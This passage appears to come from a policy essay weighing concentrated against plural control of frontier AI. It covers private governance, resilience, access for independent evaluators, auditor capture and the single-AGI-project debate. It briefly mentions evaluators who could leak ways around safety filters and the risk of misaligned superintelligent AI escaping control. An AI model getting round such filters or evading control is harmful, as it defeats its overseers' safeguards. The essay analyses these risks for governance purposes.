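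Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has a more basic objection. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from the summer of 2026, he writes that the problem was not that Anthropic decided badly but that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". That objection would also rule out refusals that pluralism needs, since Anthropic could not have held back Mythos Preview without deciding who might use it. It is stronger against the concealment, because users who know about a limit can go to another developer. Microsoft, which had other models to use, knew about another of Fable's safeguards, under which Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety filters. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted the model internally for that reason.

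Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a company exercises "private governance" when its contracts and technical choices settle socially important matters that the people affected can hardly negotiate. He considers the risk to human rights greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and cannot get those decisions effectively reviewed. Fable's hidden limit met at most three of these conditions, because other developers sell comparable models. Judging by its publicly known terms, SpaceX's claimed right to take back the Memphis data centre comes closer to meeting all four.

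Marciniak does not call such power a violation of rights in itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions and member states, and affects companies mainly through other laws. His article reviews existing literature, so it can show how concentration might harm rights but not how often it does.

### Resilience and single points of failure

A public judge with no models to sell would not have this conflict of interest, but its mistakes would still affect everyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this worry in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They criticise "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open weights. They argue that these policies leave many applications relying on a few models, so one vulnerability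 exposes them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that the policies leave society unprepared for when someone leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one.

Narayanan and Kapoor would invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, and would leave control, where possible, with the people who deploy and use AI rather than with developers or governments. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, cites programs that search software for flaws as a precedent. These programs have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but they have become mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous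 materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information.

Adding resilience to a gatekeeper can reduce the share of attacks that get through, both on average and in the worst years. Suppose a gatekeeper stops 95% of attempted attacks in a normal year, but each year has a 10% chance of failing completely, perhaps because the weights leak. On average 14.5% of attacks get through, and in a bad year all of them do. Now suppose that three independent defences nearer the target, such as patching, monitoring and backups, each stop half of the attacks that reach them. Then 12.5% get through every year. The averages are similar, but the gatekeeper's failures come all at once. With both in place, about 1.8% get through on average and 12.5% in a bad year. This is a reason to build other defences, but not to remove the gatekeeper.

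Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but they expect other developers to match any capability within months. They also concede that some of their own proposals, including open model releases and several competing regulators, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now they would pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. Their concession gives a reader who thinks such an AI is close a reason to prefer the gatekeeper. Derek Thompson, the journalist their follow-up responds to, thinks AI is different from other technologies because its new abilities surprise even its developers.

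Resilience is also harder to arrange, because legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools would all have to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has a poor record of organising this. A gatekeeper can spread a correction as fast as an error. Anthropic's new filter covered every Fable user at once, whereas nobody can force a patch onto copies of published weights.

### What outsiders can check

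Konwinski defines safety as "error correction" and credits progress in medicine and aviation to people who could openly challenge accepted practice. He wants universities and companies to share a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. Challenging accepted practice in AI is difficult now. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), academic AI researchers in a 2024 survey could typically use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no cloud-computing budget. Anthropic's first lease in Memphis covered more than 220,000 graphics processors. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

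A university group can publish a much-cited method and still have no way to check a company's claim about its largest model. Citations measure influence among researchers, and less compute does not always mean less of that influence. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more compute tended to collect more citations, but found no strong link between compute and whether researchers worked in universities or companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its title's conclusion on papers at leading language-processing conferences.

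Testing a finished model takes far less compute than building one, but it may need the owner's permission. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes the obstacles for researchers who want to test health chatbots as patients use them. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restrict large tests through a browser, and researchers who go ahead risk losing their accounts or being sued. Testing through an API is easier, but it may miss behaviour that depends on the consumer product's memory or safety filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if they followed published rules. Developers could promise this by contract without waiting for a law.

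Evaluators whom a developer invites get more access, but often little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators can usually question a model and read its answers, but not examine its internal workings. Shallow tests can miss or exaggerate dangerous abilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests just before release come too late for problems that start while a company is using a model internally. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees, which would benefit Apollo as an evaluator.

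In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

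The companies have real reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a cyberattack, and that one who studied the safety filters could leak ways around them. They think controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements can probably deal with most of these risks. The risks justify keeping some technical details secret, but they do not justify letting a developer soften or block an evaluator's conclusions.

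Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, said that the limited release of Mythos Preview kept independent experts from evaluating Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI's review of public evidence only partly made up for this, since it could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws. Opening the model to every tester would also have opened it to attackers, but Anthropic could have admitted a few testers with no stake in the programme and let them publish their findings.

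Some of these barriers would exist even with many developers, because a small company can be as secretive as a large one. Concentration makes the barriers more damaging because testers have fewer other models to turn to and may need the same companies' cooperation again. Government institutes can also be gatekeepers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined three joint tests by government AI safety institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for one test, but the documents do not show it running any model. The paper also studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed a test without controlling the compute, funding and model access never achieved more than partial independence.

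Universities can also delay their own researchers. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, coded the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI. Eight or nine did not make clear whether a researcher could start work without further institutional approval. Lavinda herself received a team account, asked her university for permission to use it, and 18 days later had received only an automated ticket. Her experience is a single case, and the two coding passes, done with a model's help, often disagreed about the less explicit terms.

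### Overseers who need the firms

Auditors who depend on developers for work have a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares them with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one could try another. In the earlier example, a neutral judge misses 10% of dangerous models, so about 1.2% of the models it passes are dangerous. If a lenient judge missed half of the dangerous models, that share would rise to 5.5%, nearly five times as high.

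Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate body collect the fees, assign the evaluators and pay them, so that developers could not shop around for evaluators. They also warn that qualified evaluators are few, and that many share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Four evaluators may therefore provide fewer than four independent opinions. State laws are only beginning to address this. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, while California's new scheme will approve verifiers without requiring anyone to use them.

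Governments also depend on the companies for information. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology firms, which have their own interests. The AI Now Institute says that AI firms and the state are merging more broadly, and that the American government and the biggest firms have made "exclusive procurement and land deals" that keep power among a few. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct government investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, faster adoption of AI by government agencies and help with sales abroad. A government that invests in a product, uses it and promotes it abroad has a lot to lose by finding it unsafe.

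The White House's request that Anthropic not widen access to Mythos shows how these motives can mix. Transformer reports that officials feared misuse, but also that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers while supplying the government. The safety request also protected the government's supply, and an outsider could not tell how much each reason mattered.

Capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, is difficult to prove. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Hemmerich et al., 2026) describes "information capture", the advantage that well-resourced companies gain by supplying regulators with large amounts of technical material. It also notes that a rule can match a company's wishes without the company having caused it, and that studies of public comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain. The government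 that AI Now describes as merging with the industry also barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's products and forced two of its models offline. A captured regulator does not usually behave this way, but these actions fit a looser version of AI Now's worry, in which officials reward or punish companies according to how useful they are, and safety supervision suffers either way.

### The single-project debate

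The most extreme form of concentration would be a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its publisher calls rough, gives reasons for and against one.

| Consideration | For one project | For several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | No Western rival to beat, and pooled compute might lengthen the lead over China | Rivals also compete to look safer and scrutinise one another, and China might respond by pooling its own compute |
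| Power | Rules could limit the project and let many companies sell its models | Fewer experts outside could expose wrongdoing, and a powerful project might ignore its rules |
| Security | Fewer systems to protect, with more government help | A single project would attract more serious attacks, and the government could protect several |

Forethought thinks it very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad. It tentatively guesses that it would be bad, because one project closely tied to the American government would make a coup or permanent dictatorship easier. That conclusion could reverse if some of its other assumptions are wrong. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other people do, and it assumes that regulation can restrain racing among several developers. It also assumes that the government can protect several projects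 from theft, though it admits it has no special expertise in security.

In Forethought's view, the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement seems to matter much more than whether there is one project or several. A single project might only train the underlying models and test their safety, then share nearly its best ones with many companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Both designs concentrate one function and keep others plural. They also leave one decision-maker in charge of the most dangerous step, so outsiders would still need access to check it. (Forethought returned to the subject in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which considers a project run jointly by governments, but it does not plan to take that work further.)

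### Careless developers and individual control

Developers vary partly because some are careless. This matters for hazards where one mistaken release is enough to cause harm. If a single strict controller made such a mistake 5% of the time, five independent developers would each have to make one only about 1% of the time to match it. Anyone who prefers several lax developers to one strict controller must therefore expect the developers to catch one another's mistakes before harm occurs, or doubt that the controller will stay strict.

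Some people in AI safety think that a company controlled by one person will have a more extreme policy, in either direction, than one where many people share the decision. The statistics support this if the members of the larger group influence the outcome. Suppose people's risk tolerance varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and call anyone more than 2 above the average reckless. If five companies are each run by a different person, there is about an 11% chance that at least one company is reckless. If each company instead has a five-person board that averages its members' views, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two members, the standard deviation across companies falls to 0.66 and the chance of at least one reckless company falls to about 0.6%. Unusually cautious companies become just as rare.

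This would be a good trade if a reckless developer can do more harm than a cautious one can prevent, which is often true because a developer can release a model alone but cannot pause the whole industry alone. But if the average policy is itself dangerous, a dissenter may be the only one to say so, and shared control makes dissenters rarer.

The evidence is thin. People who make this argument often point to Meta and xAI, where one man has the final say, and consider them weaker on safety than OpenAI or Anthropic. That comparison covers only a handful of companies, and the result may reflect the temperament of two men. The classification is also uncertain, since Google's founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company. Elon Musk does show how much one person's decisions can vary. He called Anthropic "evil" in February 2026 and leased it a data centre in May. But an institution's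 size makes its decisions steadier only if several people can block them. The Commerce Department is large, yet it imposed its controls on Fable 5 and withdrew them within 18 days.

### The two cases side by side

The table compares five disputes on the variables that matter to both sides.

| Dispute | Risk cited | Floor or ceiling | Controllers | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and Entrust | Accident and misuse | Floor | Several | Private, but argued in public | Distrust after repeated faults, with months of notice |
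| Export order on Fable 5 | Misuse | Floor | One | Public | Very fast, without a published standard |
| Fable 5's limits on AI research | Faster progress by others | Floor | One developer among several | Private and competing | Hidden, then visible after a day's protest |
| Pentagon and Claude | Failure of a military operation | Ceiling | One buyer | Public | Punished a developer for its restrictions |
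| Memphis lease | Unspecified harm | Either | One | Private and competing | Not used so far |

Concentration helps most against misuse, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. But it works only if the controller covers the substitutes, which the export order did not, since eight other models could reproduce the exploit. Against accidents, the value of concentration depends on whether one alert developer can protect everyone by warning the others. With abuse of power, the controller may itself be the danger, and making it more capable then makes the problem worse. Each side in the Pentagon dispute saw this danger in the other. Officials feared a company with a veto over military operations, and Anthropic feared a government with no outside limits on surveillance.

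The two sides agree more on safety terms than their rhetoric suggests. Both have less to fear from a low minimum standard than from an upper limit. Having several controllers also makes it easier to expose a controller whose stated reasons are a pretext, as long as they all publish their reasons and do not all answer to the same government. A public body that judges safety usually has no competing model to sell, but it may be a customer of the developer or have a political quarrel with it. A private company may understand its own systems better, but it may also profit from a rival's failure.

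Much of the disagreement is about facts. Researchers could measure how quickly competitors match a withheld capability, whether new abilities help defenders more than attackers, and how often independent evaluators find dangers that a developer missed. They could also compare how often controllers condemn competitors' models and their own for the same fault. Evidence about a first superintelligent AI is harder to get because nobody can count failures over several attempts, so people may disagree about the probability of failure for years.

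Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had complete information. Konwinski objects to a few companies making decisions for everyone even when they decide well, whereas someone who cares only about outcomes would judge the decisions by their results. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility may find that standard far too demanding. Forethought asks whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to build AGI before China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and two people who agree on both probabilities could still choose differently.
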